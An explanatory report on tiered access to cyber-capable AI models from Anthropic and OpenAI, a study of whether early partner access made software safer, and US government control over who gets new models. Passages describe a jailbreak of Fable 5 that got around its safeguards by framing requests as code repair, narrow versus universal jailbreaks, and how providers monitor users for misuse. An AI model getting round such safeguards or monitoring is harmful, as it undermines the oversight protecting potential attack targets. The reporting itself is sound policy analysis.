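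Large business customers need no such review to use Claude Security. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced in August that this code-scanning product would use Mythos 5, and Anthropic has since moved it to newer versions. Customers' staff receive reports and suggested repairs but can't tell the model to attack a server, so Anthropic has less need to know who they are. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because a list of flaws in stolen code would still be useful to a thief.

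In October, Anthropic (2026) added two more such routes. Open-source projects that opt in to OSS Scanner get free, regular scans by the company's strongest models. The Critical Infrastructure Defense Program provides engineers and the models to organisations that protect the control systems of power grids, water supplies and transport.

On 30 November, Anthropic gave US public bodies another option by making Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 available in AWS GovCloud, a part of Amazon's cloud built for government work. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) explains that approved customers can use Mythos there on material subject to ITAR, the US export rules for military technology. US citizens operate the infrastructure. GovCloud changes where the model runs and what data it may handle, but agencies still have to apply and be vetted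 through the Cyber Verification Program.

### A hospital checks its server

Suppose a hospital runs a website where patients see their test results, and a security bulletin reports a serious flaw in the site's software. The security team asks an agent whether the flaw affects the hospital's server.

An agent with standard safeguards can do a good part of this work. It can check whether the hospital runs an affected version of the software, look for signs of a break-in and explain how to install the fix. OpenAI published a similar case in May, involving a real flaw in a widely used web tool. The default GPT-5.5 refused to write a working attack but offered to build a version checker or search the logs. In some cases the classifier stopped the conversation and the user got a message about Trusted Access for Cyber.

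The version number doesn't always show whether attackers can exploit the flaw. The hospital may have configured its server so that they can't reach it, or a supplier may have fixed it without changing the number. The team might then want to build a copy of the server, without patient data, and test whether an attack works before and after the repair. In OpenAI's example, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access did this kind of work, building a vulnerable test server and a working demonstration. Anthropic's Defense Access covers the same task.

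Testing the real server requires more access. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declined to attack a live address and suggested safer checks. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program for the live test and tried it on a local copy. Today the hospital would need Daybreak Red or Red Team Access for the live test. A hospital without its own testers would hire a firm, which would need its own approval from Anthropic and separate permission to serve clients. The hospital wouldn't need Specialized Access and almost certainly couldn't get it.

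Most hospitals should probably test only on the copy. That is enough to answer the question, and an attack on a working server could interrupt care. The higher tiers matter more for teams that must find out how far an intruder could get through a whole network.

At each level, the agent has only the team's claim that the server belongs to the hospital. The companies check applicants but rely on promises, contracts and later review to control which systems they target. In OpenAI's example, the request for a live test gave only a web address. OpenAI acknowledged in May that it would need stronger assurance about which systems users target before it could broaden access.

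Review can also take too long. Even two days is slow if attackers are already exploiting a security flaw, and a Red Team review can take weeks. A hospital that first applies for access on the day the flaw is announced will have to rely on the public version.

### Records and removal

Anthropic keeps the prompts and answers of Mythos users for 30 days by default. It is often hard to tell a user's purpose from one request, so the company looks for patterns across many. For example, one question about a flaw in hospital software looks harmless, but asking it about 40 hospitals in one afternoon looks suspicious. Human reviewers also read some of the conversations that automated systems flag.

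Customers understandably dislike this, because a security team's conversations may describe flaws it hasn't repaired yet, and a copy on Anthropic's computers gives thieves another place to steal them from. Anthropic's answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which was still in private testing in November with customers including Salesforce and Stripe. The customer stores the records in its own cloud account, where Anthropic's automated monitoring runs on them, and by default the customer does any human review.

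Having customers review their own conduct protects privacy well but weakens the check on dishonest ones. Until that arrangement becomes generally available, organisations already exempt from data retention can keep that exemption for internal work in the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic therefore has no record to examine later for some approved users of the least restricted models.

Customers approved for OpenAI's Daybreak must arrange any exemption from data retention separately. Those with an exemption who want GPT-6 Cyber must also set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's access guide gives no retention period.

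Either company can end access quickly. OpenAI's contract lets it suspend a customer at its sole discretion, without a refund, to protect its services or its business. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion when it sees activity that violates its policies. If an organisation on Anthropic's developer platform exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users, all its workspaces automatically lose their special access until it is back within the limit.

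Closing a user's account can't undo what they have already learned or disable an attack program that the model has already written for them. Removal also depends on somebody noticing the misuse, and a vetted organisation may not be the one at fault. Just Security reports that at least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. Background checks, short-lived access keys and the rule that testing firms apply for access in their own name all address this weakness, but they rely partly on organisations' own statements about their security.

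An applicant that Anthropic turns down keeps its access to the public models and any lower tier it has been granted, and can apply again after seven days with better evidence. One version of the help page had an "Appeals" section, where Anthropic said it expected to decline some eligible applicants by mistake. It advised them to check, for example, that they had signed in to the right account. Neither company describes a way to appeal to anyone outside the company.

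### Google's Argon launch

Google also limited access to its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, when it announced the model on 30 September 2026, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Because the restriction applied to initial access, the launch looks more like OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 Sol to selected partners in June than Anthropic's lasting division between Fable and Mythos. It is unclear how Google chose the first users, whether they got weaker safeguards than other customers, and what would end the restriction.

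In the table below, "not stated" means the company's main announcement or guide for the program doesn't give the rule, and "unclear" marks the unresolved points about Argon.

| Program | Entry test | Permitted use | Monitoring | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (until October 2026) | Anthropic's choice; from June, security requirements whose details are not stated | Defensive work on critical software | Not stated | Not stated |
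| Daybreak Blue (successor to the verified-defender level of Trusted Access for Cyber) | Identity and intended use; individuals must be 18 or over | Defensive work on systems the user owns or may test | Yes; retention period not stated | Support for wrongly blocked requests; none stated for refused applicants |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations; further approval for GPT-6 Cyber | Authorised attack tests and vulnerability research | Yes; retention period not stated | As for Blue |
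| Cyber Verification Program, Defense Access | Identity, security work and account protection | Investigating incidents; checking flaws | 30 days' retention by default, with exemptions | Reapply after seven days |
| Cyber Verification Program, Red Team Access | Proof of authority and skill; background checks | Authorised simulated attacks | As for Defense Access | Reapply after seven days |
| Cyber Verification Program, Specialized Access | Proof of need; review with the US government | Authorised attack tests of critical systems | As for Defense Access | Reapply after seven days |
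| Life Sciences Verification Program | Vetted life scientists; detailed criteria not stated | Professional research and development in biology | 30 days' retention by default | Not stated |
| Gemini 4 Argon, initial access | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

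## Did early access for a few firms make software safer?

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations first so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. In its May 2026 update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic described this as an "asymmetric advantage" for the most important defenders. For the plan to work, a partner has to find a flaw that attackers would otherwise have used, write a fix and get customers to install it before the attackers act. Fixing a flaw that no attacker would have noticed improves the code but doesn't prevent an attack.

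The most careful test so far of whether early access made software safer is a November 2026 study by Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London. He uses public records of software flaws, so his results don't depend on Anthropic's figures.

### The firms and the records

An authorised organisation normally assigns a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number to each software flaw that a vendor or researcher publishes. The record includes the date, the affected products and often the finder's name. Mosk collected all 176,384 CVEs published between January 2024 and October 2026 and added 720 flaws found only in China's national database. To learn which flaws attackers had used, he checked two catalogues, one from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and one from the security company VulnCheck.

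He studied 13 firms with access: the eleven outside launch partners, Anthropic itself, and IBM, which joined in May. He compared them mainly with 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and many makers of routers and cameras. Since September 2025 Anthropic has barred companies under Chinese majority ownership from all its models, so none of these firms could have joined. Anthropic also bars Russian companies, but few of them publish CVEs. The nine in the sample add only 10 flaws and don't change the result.

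Chinese firms differ from Microsoft or Apple in many ways, so Mosk also used a comparison group of 26 large firms from outside China, including Oracle, Adobe, Intel and five big banks. Anthropic did not name the organisations it admitted in June, so Mosk couldn't tell which of the 26 still lacked access from then on. This comparison therefore stops at the end of May and covers only two months after the launch.

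### How the comparison works

Mosk compares the change in flaw counts at firms with access to Mythos to the change at firms without it, a standard method called *difference-in-differences*. Counting only a partner's flaws before and after April would not isolate the effect of Mythos, because public AI tools were also improving and more people were looking for flaws.

In this invented example, Firm A gets early access, and its published flaws rise from 20 a month to 50. Firm B gets no access, and its published flaws rise from 10 a month to 15, or 50%. If Firm A's count would also have risen 50% without access, it would have reached 30 a month. The estimated effect of access is then 20 extra published flaws a month, or 67% more than the expected 30.

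This answer assumes that both firms' counts would have grown at the same rate without early access. If A has a larger security team and would have doubled its count to 40 anyway, access added only 10 flaws a month to that count, or 25%, and the method overstates the effect.

Mosk makes this comparison for all 280 firms at once, over the six months before and after the launch. He uses logarithms to compare proportional growth rather than raw counts. This matters because, before the launch, a typical partner published 29 flaws a month, while even the 27 best-known Chinese firms averaged only five.

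### More flaws found, and fixes that kept pace

The partner firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms', which Mosk puts at about 36 more flaws per firm each month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, which could do more damage than the median flaw, rose by about 150%.

The increase went well beyond the errors that AI finds most easily. Mistakes in how a program uses memory are relatively easy to confirm because they often crash it. Recognizing flaws such as missing permission checks requires understanding what the software is supposed to do, yet these flaws rose about as much.

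The partners also weren't just publishing old findings. A CVE number is usually reserved once a vendor has accepted a report or confirmed a flaw. Mosk found that the median time from reservation to publication fell from 75 days to 22 for the partners' flaws. Their disclosures of flaws that had waited longer than 90 days did not rise relative to those of the Chinese firms.

The gains were uneven. Between June and September, Google published 671 flaws a month, up from 70 before the launch, and Microsoft published 592, up from about 100. The Linux Foundation's monthly count rose only from 8.9 to 9.5, and CrowdStrike published almost nothing in either period. JPMorganChase published no CVEs during the study, so this method can't detect any benefit to the bank's own systems.

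More discoveries might have overwhelmed the people who write fixes. To check, Mosk used records from the Zero Day Initiative, a program that passes outside researchers' reports to vendors and records the report date and the fix. He found no slowdown at partner firms relative to other vendors, and could rule out one of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, which package fixes for their own users, still took a median of one day to pass on the partners' fixes.

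These records cover only flaws that vendors fixed and disclosed, so they can't show how many others are still waiting to be fixed or disclosed.

### What happened to outside researchers

Many large vendors run *bug bounties*, programs that pay outside researchers for reporting flaws. Most of these researchers work independently and had no access to Mythos. Mosk followed 7,237 of them, all credited with a flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on the partner firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than researchers with no such history, but about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China. They were no more likely to stop work altogether.

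This shift could benefit the firms without access, since skilled people turned to their code. But for the 981 researchers who had focused mostly on partner code, the fall was only about one flaw per person every two years. Mosk also found signs that their work on partner code was already declining in 2025, before Mythos, so part of the shift may have happened anyway.

Many new outsiders began reporting flaws to the partner firms, so the 57% figure doesn't mean that outside reporting fell. After the launch, the average partner published 54 externally reported flaws a month, up from 18. Flaws credited to the partners' own teams rose from 4 to 32, and those with no known finder rose from 7 to 30. Outside reports therefore account for more of the rise than internal ones.

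The outside reports are evidence against the idea that access to Mythos explains everything. Some of them may have come from Anthropic or another partner searching shared code. The rest suggest that public AI tools, or greater interest in these firms' products, were also raising the count. The comparison with Chinese firms corrects for these other influences only to the extent that they affected Chinese products equally.

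### Did attackers use fewer flaws?

Before the launch, attackers used 1.4% of the partners' flaws within a month of publication. That share then fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms. The table shows Mosk's two comparisons, and "uncertain" marks changes that are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Share of partners' flaws that attackers used | Against Chinese firms | Against 26 large non-Chinese firms |
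|---|---|---|
| Within one month of publication | −0.9 points, from 1.4% | −0.6 points, from 1.6% (uncertain) |
| Within three months of publication | −0.8 points, from 1.7% (uncertain) | −1.2 points, from 1.9% |
| Already in use at publication | −0.8 points, from 1.2% | −0.9 points, from 1.4% |

A fall of about two-thirds in the share of published flaws that attackers use doesn't necessarily mean fewer attacks, because the share also falls when firms publish more flaws. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that attackers use 14 of the 1,000 flaws a group of firms publishes, or 1.4%. If the firms then publish 2,000 and attackers still use 14, the share halves to 0.7%, but customers face as many attacks as before.

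Both before and after the launch, the partners published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers used within three months. Mosk concludes that the share of flaws attackers used fell because the partners published more flaws, though he calls the decline suggestive rather than established. The counts are small, so he can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall.

Early access may still have helped. More disclosures could have made things worse, because each one tells attackers where to look. Published attack code for the partners' flaws rose by about two-thirds, roughly in line with disclosures, and a widely used scoring system rated the new flaws just as likely to attract attacks as the older ones. But the number of flaws that attackers used did not go up. One possible reason is that attackers have limited time and choose only the most profitable flaws. In August, Patrick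 Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, described the same pattern across software generally on the podcast Open Source Security (2026), saying that the number of CVEs had risen sharply but the number that attackers exploited was not growing year over year.

The number of *zero-days*, flaws that attackers are already using when they become public, did not fall. A fall would have been the strongest evidence for the defenders' advantage. Mosk expects any effect to be delayed, since attackers had probably developed most of the April-to-September zero-days before the launch. The partners also have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large drop would be hard to detect in half a year.

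Early access doesn't guarantee that a partner finds a flaw before attackers do. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reported in November that a suspected Chinese espionage group had been using a previously unknown flaw in VMware vCenter, a tool for managing servers, since at least early September. Broadcom, which owns VMware and was a launch partner, released a fix more than two months later. One case is weak evidence about the average, but it fits with Mosk's finding that zero-days have not become rarer.

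### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic chose some of the largest and best-staffed technology firms in the world as partners. They might have found more flaws in 2026 even without Mythos, because they had the money and people to make the most of any new tool. Mosk tested for this by repeating the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier, in April 2025, and found no effect. He also saw no clear divergence in the months before early access began. Removing any single partner from the sample leaves an increase of between about 100% and 139%. These checks make a long-running difference between the groups unlikely, but they can't rule out that something else began to help large American firms in the spring of 2026.

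Part of the gain may have come from Anthropic's other models, which Chinese firms also could not use. The company released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and when Mosk allows for a separate effect starting that month, the estimated effect of Mythos Preview shrinks from about 120% to about 63%. The smaller figure may be too low, because partners were already using Mythos Preview in March and this calculation attributes that month's rise to Opus. Still, the drop suggests that public models produced a good part of the gain.

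Against the 26 large non-Chinese firms, the increase was only about 40%, with a 95% range from roughly a 5% fall to a 107% rise. This comparison probably understates the effect. It ends before the partners' disclosures peaked, and it may include firms that had Mythos all along, since Anthropic named few of the organisations it admitted alongside the launch partners. Cloudflare is probably one such firm. Mosk counts it among the firms without access, but Anthropic's May update described Cloudflare's results with Mythos Preview.

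As the outside researchers moved to other firms' code, they raised the number of flaws reported there, which also makes the gap between partners and non-partners look smaller. Given all this, an increase in disclosures of between 40% and 120% seems plausible, and only part of the uncertainty is statistical.

Since September 2021, China has required vendors to report flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days and barred researchers from publishing details before a fix exists. These rules don't distort the comparison if they stay the same, because the method compares each firm with its own past. If China had tightened them after April, however, Chinese disclosures would have fallen for reasons unrelated to AI.

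Mosk found no sign that flaws in Chinese software were being withheld from the public. Chinese vendors published 62 flaws per month in their own products after the launch, up from 46 before. The share published through independent organisations, which don't need the vendor's cooperation, hardly changed. He acknowledges that no public record could reveal flaws that the authorities kept out of every database.

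The Chinese firms also had AI tools, from developers such as DeepSeek and Z.ai, so the study measures what Mythos added to the tools that others already had. This effect is smaller than the total effect of AI on software security, but it is more useful for a decision about early access.

### What the partners counted

Partners' own figures are much larger. In May, Anthropic reported that it and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month, and that several partners were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic later reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, based on figures from only some of the participating organisations.

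Software vendors and researchers worldwide published about 176,000 CVEs in the 34 months that Mosk studied. The partners' count reached three-quarters of that number in four months only because they were counting something different. Their totals include flaws in private systems that outsiders never use, which nobody needs to publish. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, about 400 of them serious, in systems it runs itself, yet Mosk's data include no published flaws for it in April or May. Several partners may also have counted the same flaw in code they share.

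The partners' totals also lack a comparison group. Ordinary testing or a public model would have found some of those flaws anyway. The 129,000 figure is not broken down by severity, and partners with impressive results have more reason to report them than partners that found little.

The totals are still useful evidence of how much work it takes to search for flaws. According to Anthropic, one analyst at the consulting firm Booz Allen used Mythos Preview to review eight working systems in twelve days, which the firm estimated would otherwise have taken a larger team several months. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one release of its Firefox browser while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier release with Opus 4.6. Mozilla's result is better evidence about safety than a count of discoveries because it includes the repairs.

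A third kind of count uses the public record but doesn't compare firms with and without access. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 serious CVEs in June and 2,500 in July across 21 large organisations, up from a previous monthly high of about 490 before Mythos. The group includes firms that were not launch partners, such as Samsung and SAP, so the rise reflects more than the first round of access.

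Counting only the flaws credited to the program, by contrast, undercounts what partners found. An early count by VulnCheck found 40 CVEs credited to Anthropic's researchers, only one of which named Glasswing. Partners have little reason to mention the tool they used, so credits miss most of their work. Mosk avoids this by counting every flaw in a partner's products, whoever found it.

### Fixing is slower than finding

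Finding a flaw doesn't make software safer until someone fixes it. By convention, researchers keep a new flaw private for up to 90 days, or until about 45 days after a fix if the fix comes sooner. Many of the flaws found in the first months were therefore still private when the partners announced their totals.

Mosk's estimate implies about 470 additional disclosures a month across the 13 firms. A larger group found 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Even allowing for the group's size, the gap suggests that a great many findings had not yet been dealt with. The study may therefore underestimate how much Mythos found. But the backlog also weakens the case that early access had already made software safer, because customers are still running code with those flaws.

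The delays are easiest to see in open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. By late May, Mythos Preview had flagged an estimated 6,202 serious flaws in more than 1,000 projects. Security firms checked 1,752 of them and found that about 91% were real, though only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the volunteers who maintain the projects. The volunteers had fixed 75 of these, and some asked the company to send reports more slowly. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called it a big problem that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it.

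In the same update, Anthropic said that the 90 days had not yet passed, so more fixes would follow. Six months later, the figures in its public ledger of these findings are disappointing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports Garrity's analysis of the figures as of 2 November.

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Found, according to Anthropic | 37,966 |
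| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Left after removal of duplicates and withdrawn findings | 5,276 |
| Reported to maintainers, with no fix marked | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

The last number is probably too low. Garrity's earlier *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* noted that the ledger marked only 27 findings as fixed when Anthropic had mentioned 88 published advisories. Maintainers also sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. But even if the true number of fixes were five times higher, about four-fifths of the confirmed findings would remain open.

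The quality of the reports matters as much as their number, because every false one takes up time that a volunteer could have spent on a repair. Daniel Stenberg, the maintainer of curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. He analysed 34, judged that 19 were not security flaws, and confirmed six as minor. Projects that have been checked less heavily than curl may get a higher share of real flaws. Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws by October, and it has sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for everything.

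Companies that own their code can fix flaws much faster than projects that rely on volunteers. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, business customers used Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to fix more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says they were faster mostly because they were repairing their own code and didn't need to persuade volunteers. This fits Mosk's finding that large vendors did not slow down. Repairs depend on people with the time and authority to change the code, so a stronger agent speeds up the work only where such people exist. Anthropic said in June that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and distributing the repairs.

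A patch protects only those who install it, and Mosk has no data on installation. It can briefly increase the danger for everyone else, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. Help Net Security reports that Google found at least one criminal or hostile operation whose AI agent turns a newly released patch into a working attack with no human help. If this becomes common, customers who take a month to update will get less protection from vendors' faster patches, and could be worse off than if nobody had found the flaw.

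### How long the head start lasts

The case for early access depends on how long attackers must wait for an equally capable tool. Open-weight models are the clearest measure of that wait because attackers can remove their safeguards. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The Decoder reported that the open models were much cheaper to run and that AISI had warned of less time for defenders to prepare.

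A gap of four to seven months from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April would have ended between early August and early November 2026. The gap is probably longer, because Epoch AI's benchmark estimate put Mythos about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. If open models follow that trend four to seven months behind, they would match Mythos 11 to 14 months after April, between March and June 2027. Both ranges are rough, and the wide margin of error in Epoch AI's estimate could move the later one substantially in either direction.

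The evidence so far favours the later date. The Decoder reports that even Kimi K3 remained far behind the leading American models at writing attacks. In June, Anthropic forecast that rivals would catch up within 6 to 12 months, which is roughly the same period.

A head start of four months is short compared with the time repairs take. A firm that finds a flaw in the third month may still be within the 90-day window when the advantage ends. A head start of a year gives vendors time for several rounds of searching and fixing, and their customers time to install the fixes. Whether early access helps therefore depends heavily on how long the lag is and on which code partners search first. They gain most by starting with the code that attackers are most likely to target.

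The consequences for firms left out depend on where they are. American and European companies had to wait about 21 weeks after the launch partners' access became public, but they did not have to wait for open-weight models. From 1 September, any customer could use Fable 5.1 to search for flaws. If attackers get a comparable open model only in 2027, these companies still have some months to use a strong agent before attackers do.

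Chinese and Russian firms can't use Anthropic's models. Open-weight models give them no head start, because attackers get those models on the same day. A Chinese developer could give selected vendors a head start by offering them its strongest model before publishing it. Mosk raises the broader question of whether excluded countries will build their own defensive models.

Most organisations mainly run software written by others. They would probably benefit more from installing their vendors' fixes within days than from joining the program.

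## What happened when the US government began to influence who gets access?

In April 2026 Anthropic decided for itself which firms could use Mythos Preview. Less than three months later it needed the government's agreement to restore its customers' access to Mythos 5, and OpenAI was launching its newest model to only about 20 customers because officials had asked it to. Congress had passed no law giving officials this role. The administration used an executive order, an export-control directive and a series of requests, and only the directive legally bound a company.

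### The June order

President Trump had planned to sign an order on advanced AI at a ceremony on 21 May. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the White House postponed the ceremony over concerns that the order could make American companies less competitive. The final version cut the proposed government review of new models from 90 days to 30. Trump signed it in private on 2 June.

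An executive order directs federal agencies and can't normally oblige a private company to do anything. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* therefore assigns tasks to the agencies and invites developers to cooperate. The agencies build a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles US electronic intelligence, sets the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask officials whether a model it is still building will reach that level. If it will, the developer can let the government use the model for up to 30 days, and they then choose together which trusted partners get early access.

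The order counts the 30 days back from the day the developer plans to release the model to its other trusted partners, not from public release, as news reports usually say. The government thus gets access first and the partners second, and the order sets no date for the public. The order also covers only hacking, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers would not qualify.

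Some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that must approve new drugs before companies can sell them. According to Tech Policy Press, both the May draft and the final order ruled this out, and the final text bars any reading that would create a compulsory licence. The order also creates no right to enforce it in court, so a firm that officials keep off the partner list can't use it to challenge them.

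Lawyers and politicians disagreed about how much the order would change. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, called it voluntary in form but pointed to the substantial procedures it set up, including the classified tests and the review period. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, thought the order too weak because companies could still release powerful models.

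### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a much stronger power. Anthropic, which had put Fable 5 on general sale on 9 June, received a letter on the evening of 12 June telling it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

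The department relied on export controls, the rules on who may receive sensitive American goods and technology. Under these rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States generally counts as an export to that person's home country. This helps explain why the ban also covered foreigners living in the US and, as Fortune (2026) reported, Anthropic's non-citizen staff. The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case of the US using export controls this way.

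The directive barred foreigners from using the models but, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out, did not tell Anthropic to shut the models down for Americans. Anthropic did so anyway to be sure of complying, because an ordinary AI subscription doesn't involve a citizenship check. Anthropic put the number of people affected in the hundreds of millions.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, which officials had described to the company only verbally. Someone had apparently found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic understood that the method was to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In a demonstration Anthropic saw, this turned up a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic said other public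 models, including GPT-5.5, could find them without any workaround.

Much of the dispute concerns the difference between narrow and universal jailbreaks. A narrow jailbreak gets a model to answer some forbidden requests in particular circumstances, while a universal one gets it to answer nearly all of them. A universal jailbreak of Fable would have turned the public product into something close to Mythos. Anthropic said that no tester had found one for Fable 5 in thousands of hours of testing, though it expected that somebody eventually would. It aimed to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to watch for any that occurred. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, no frontier developer could release a new model.

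On 26 June, two weeks after the shutdown, the administration allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US organisations. Fable 5 was still offline, so the more dangerous version returned before the one with safeguards. That order makes sense if officials worried mainly that anonymous users would defeat Fable's classifiers, since they could check the Mythos customers by name. Fable 5 returned later, after the government had worked with Anthropic to strengthen its security (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

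### Twenty customers for GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Two days before the launch, its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick during a series of talks between AI executives and officials. OpenAI then limited the launch to roughly 20 customers it didn't name. The Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* quotes the company's objection that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default".

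OpenAI also gave its own reason for going slowly, which was that combining GPT-5.6 Sol with other tools might create unforeseen risks. It said the model itself did not cross the company's risk threshold and was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks. But Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and attributed it to the government's request, so OpenAI would probably have opened the model to everyone that day if officials had not intervened.

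The sources differ on how much control the government had over the choice of the 20 customers. An Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times describes them as approved by the administration. In its announcement, quoted by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, OpenAI said it had shared their participation with the government, which it could have done without giving officials a veto.

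The government cleared a broad launch on 8 July, and GPT-5.6 reached the public the next day, 13 days late. The Center for American Progress sees this as effectively a licence. OpenAI had seen the government force Anthropic's two best models offline two weeks earlier, so it had an obvious reason to agree to a request. It is fair to infer that OpenAI felt this pressure, since Altman had publicly opposed the delay but accepted it.

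### Who picks the trusted partners?

On 17 July CNBC reported that the administration was now dictating which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), two unnamed people familiar with the matter told CNBC that Anthropic needed government approval for its Glasswing partners and OpenAI needed it for its Daybreak partners. The White House replied that participation was voluntary.

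CNBC also reported on Gold Eagle, a new government program. Quartz (2026) summarised the same report more cautiously, writing that the administration was moving to take control and that Gold Eagle *would* create a central body with authority over which partners get new models.

Gold Eagle appears to be the cybersecurity clearinghouse that the June order told the Treasury to set up within 30 days. Its job under the order is to coordinate searches for software flaws, check the findings, and decide which repairs come first. This could prevent duplicate work, since several Glasswing partners may scan the same open-source code and send the same report to the volunteers who maintain it. But this part of the order doesn't mention choosing who may use a model. The only authority for that is the separate provision on trusted partners, which tells officials to "collaborate" with developers.

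The best evidence on who chooses trusted partners came out of a lawsuit in the autumn. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that litigates against abuses of government power, had asked for the records that identify them. The government refused to release the records but had to list what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on a small news site, summarises the list. It includes 28 records, dated from 25 June to 17 September, that identify partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. They are emails to AI companies, plus one Commerce Department letter.

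This supports CNBC's sources on the main point, because officials were clearing named organisations. The first record predates Gold Eagle and is from the day before GPT-5.6's limited launch and Mythos 5's return. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, handled the lists. But the records indicate that the companies had a larger role than CNBC described. The government says the partner names came from confidential customer lists the companies submitted, so the companies apparently proposed customers and officials cleared them. Outsiders cannot tell how often officials removed a name, or whether they ever added one.

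The White House may also be right that participation is voluntary, in the sense that no company has to join. But a company that joins may still need approval for each customer. The risk of declining is less clear, though Anthropic's experience in June would make any developer cautious.

Firms that wanted to become partners knew even less. In September The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly one of the most sought-after things in corporate America, and the program as puzzling to people outside the administration. The government has published neither an application form nor criteria, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic publish a form and at least some criteria for their own programs.

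### The unpublished framework

The June order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary review process. On 3 August the White House announced that it had met the deadline but declined to describe the result. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

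Some of the framework's contents leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites sources who said that a covered model is a closed model with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and that the framework doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, officials and companies would have to keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Employees' access would also be limited. If this means the developer's employees, the framework would restrict internal deployment, which most AI laws barely address. It may instead mean government employees, since the order asked for protection against insiders when officials handle a company's model.

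The framework leaves out open-weight models, and its text rules out any reading that would restrict them after release. This is a strange gap if the purpose is to catch dangerous models in time, since a check before release matters most for models that nobody can recall. But the strongest open-weight models in the summer of 2026 included Chinese ones such as Kimi K3, which a voluntary American process would not have reached anyway.

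Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision to keep the framework private "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology. Fortune (2026) reported that five Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, wrote to ask for details. Firms that officials had not briefed might also decline to submit their models because they didn't know what they would be agreeing to, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

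On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to release the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) has signatories from both left and right, including Public Citizen and Americans for Prosperity. The signatories accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts for national security or confidentiality, but wanted it to publish the standards, requirements and process. They argued that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies, and that Congress needed to see it before writing its own laws.

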